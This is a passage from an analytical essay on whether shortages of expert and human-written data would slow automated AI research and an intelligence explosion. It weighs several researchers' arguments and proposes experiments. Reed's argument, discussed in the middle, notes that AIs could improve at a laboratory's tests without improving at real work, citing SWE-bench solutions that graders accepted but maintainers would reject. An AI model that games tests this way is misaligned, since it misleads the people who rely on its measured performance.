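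Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. The objection is sound, since a small share of spending doesn't show that an input is easy to replace. But Greenblatt was answering Patel's own argument that the high prices companies pay for data show how important it is. Neither argument shows what would happen if the supply of expert data stopped growing.

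The evidence for automation is strongest for pretraining text, because automated researchers could compare corpora by experiment. These experiments can be cheap. At nanochat's speed, one of the largest runs in Patel and Han's study would take about 46 minutes on eight H100s and cost around $18. However, most of the study's corpora are selections from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han point out that researchers can improve a fixed collection only so far.

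For post-training, Greenblatt's argument depends on AIs carrying over skills from small research tasks to frontier research. They would practise on tasks with checkable results, such as training a tiny model quickly or finding a bug planted in training code. He expects the transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He thinks AIs may struggle most with decisions about very large experiments, since a company can run only a few of them and mistakes are expensive.

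Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), but expects data to slow the process. So far, developers have improved data largely by extracting existing human knowledge from web pages, expert demonstrations and software. To surpass the best human work, AIs would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. Davidson thinks this is possible because checking an answer to a hard problem is often easier than finding one.

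Today's models learned how the Transformer works from millions of human-written explanations and programs. None would exist for a method that an AI had just invented, so the AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples before its successors could use the method well.

Davidson argues that these costs would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so an acceleration would start more slowly but still continue. In the earlier example with an r of 1.25, making each doubling take 50% longer changes the times from 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months to 9, 7.8 and 6.8 months, which still get shorter. But this depends on the proportion staying constant. If the multiplier of 1.5 grew by 15% with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration.

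Davidson would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long. The best evidence for a small effect is that data in some fields is already close to the level of top experts, and progress there may not have slowed. That evidence is weak because human experts still help make the data. Davidson also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

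Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that most work goes unrecorded. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiation, for example, but few complete records of negotiations and their results. According to Reed, simulation wouldn't replace these records, because an isolated laboratory couldn't tell whether its simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones, so its AIs might improve at its tests without improving at the work.

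Reed's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real programs. The programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. This shows that even in software, which has unusually good tests, the results can mislead a laboratory. Davidson answers that a learning method can transfer even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero, for example, learned both chess and Go with the same method, although a network trained on one can't play the other. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could find the best general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

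Reed's essay is mainly about AI that is superhuman at every kind of work, while r concerns AI research, which a company can observe in its own offices. Reed's argument is therefore more damaging to forecasts that AI would master the rest of the economy soon after automating its own development than to forecasts of automated AI research. But Reed also told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI research itself depends on unwritten knowledge and on studies that nobody has run yet.

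Some people who build or study training data agree that experts are hard to replace. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes RL environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits the work, and that rushing it would "just produce slop". He sells such work, but also has direct experience of the problem. Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers' reliance on expert-built material is a sign that models still lack an essential ability to learn, and thought it unlikely that this approach would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

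For AI research, the evidence seems to favour Greenblatt on selecting and processing text, while the case for environments is less settled. An analyst could therefore calculate r twice, once including the contribution of bought data, as if AIs could supply it, and once subtracting it. In the example with a weight of 0.5, this gives a range of 1.44 to 2.08, so the dispute would affect the speed of the acceleration but not whether it happens. With Tadepalli's lower figures, the dispute could also determine whether the acceleration happens at all.

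### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that controlled experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of existing data. The table combines their proposals with others from Greenblatt and from Patel and Han.

| Experiment | What it would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and corpora with much more compute | Data's share of the gain, and whether it changes with scale | Cost of large runs |
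| Expand a small, high-quality corpus with synthetic text, and compare this with repeating the original | Whether AIs can replace new human text | Results may depend on the choice of test |
| Post-train models with old or new methods, and with many or few human experts | How much of the gain in post-training required people | Old methods may not suit new models |
| Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets | How much research output depends on compute | Small budgets may hide discoveries that need scale |
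| Test methods found in small runs at frontier scale | Whether research can advance without larger experiments | Few organisations have enough compute |

Greenblatt proposed two versions of the post-training experiment. In one, a current model would build a training process with today's methods, internet data and very little expert help. In the other, it would use methods from 2024 and a large amount of expert work. He predicts that the first would do quite well. Comparing only these two would show which package is better, but not how much the methods and the experts each contributed. Two more versions, one with old methods and little expert work and one with new methods and a lot, would allow the gain to be divided between methods and experts, as with recipes and corpora. Greenblatt also notes that a model may have trouble producing a successor more capable than itself, which could make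 all four results hard to interpret.

Assigning compute budgets to teams at random would address the main weakness in Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that laboratories chose their own mix of staff and chips. If teams with four times the compute made twice as much progress, compute's exponent would be about 0.5. The teams would need enough time to develop new ideas, or the experiment would mostly measure how quickly they could test ideas they already had.

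An AI company could also narrow the range without a new experiment by publishing its efficiency gain at fixed training compute and the growth of its research staff, experiment compute and purchased data over the same period. Outsiders could then calculate r without combining figures from different companies and years.
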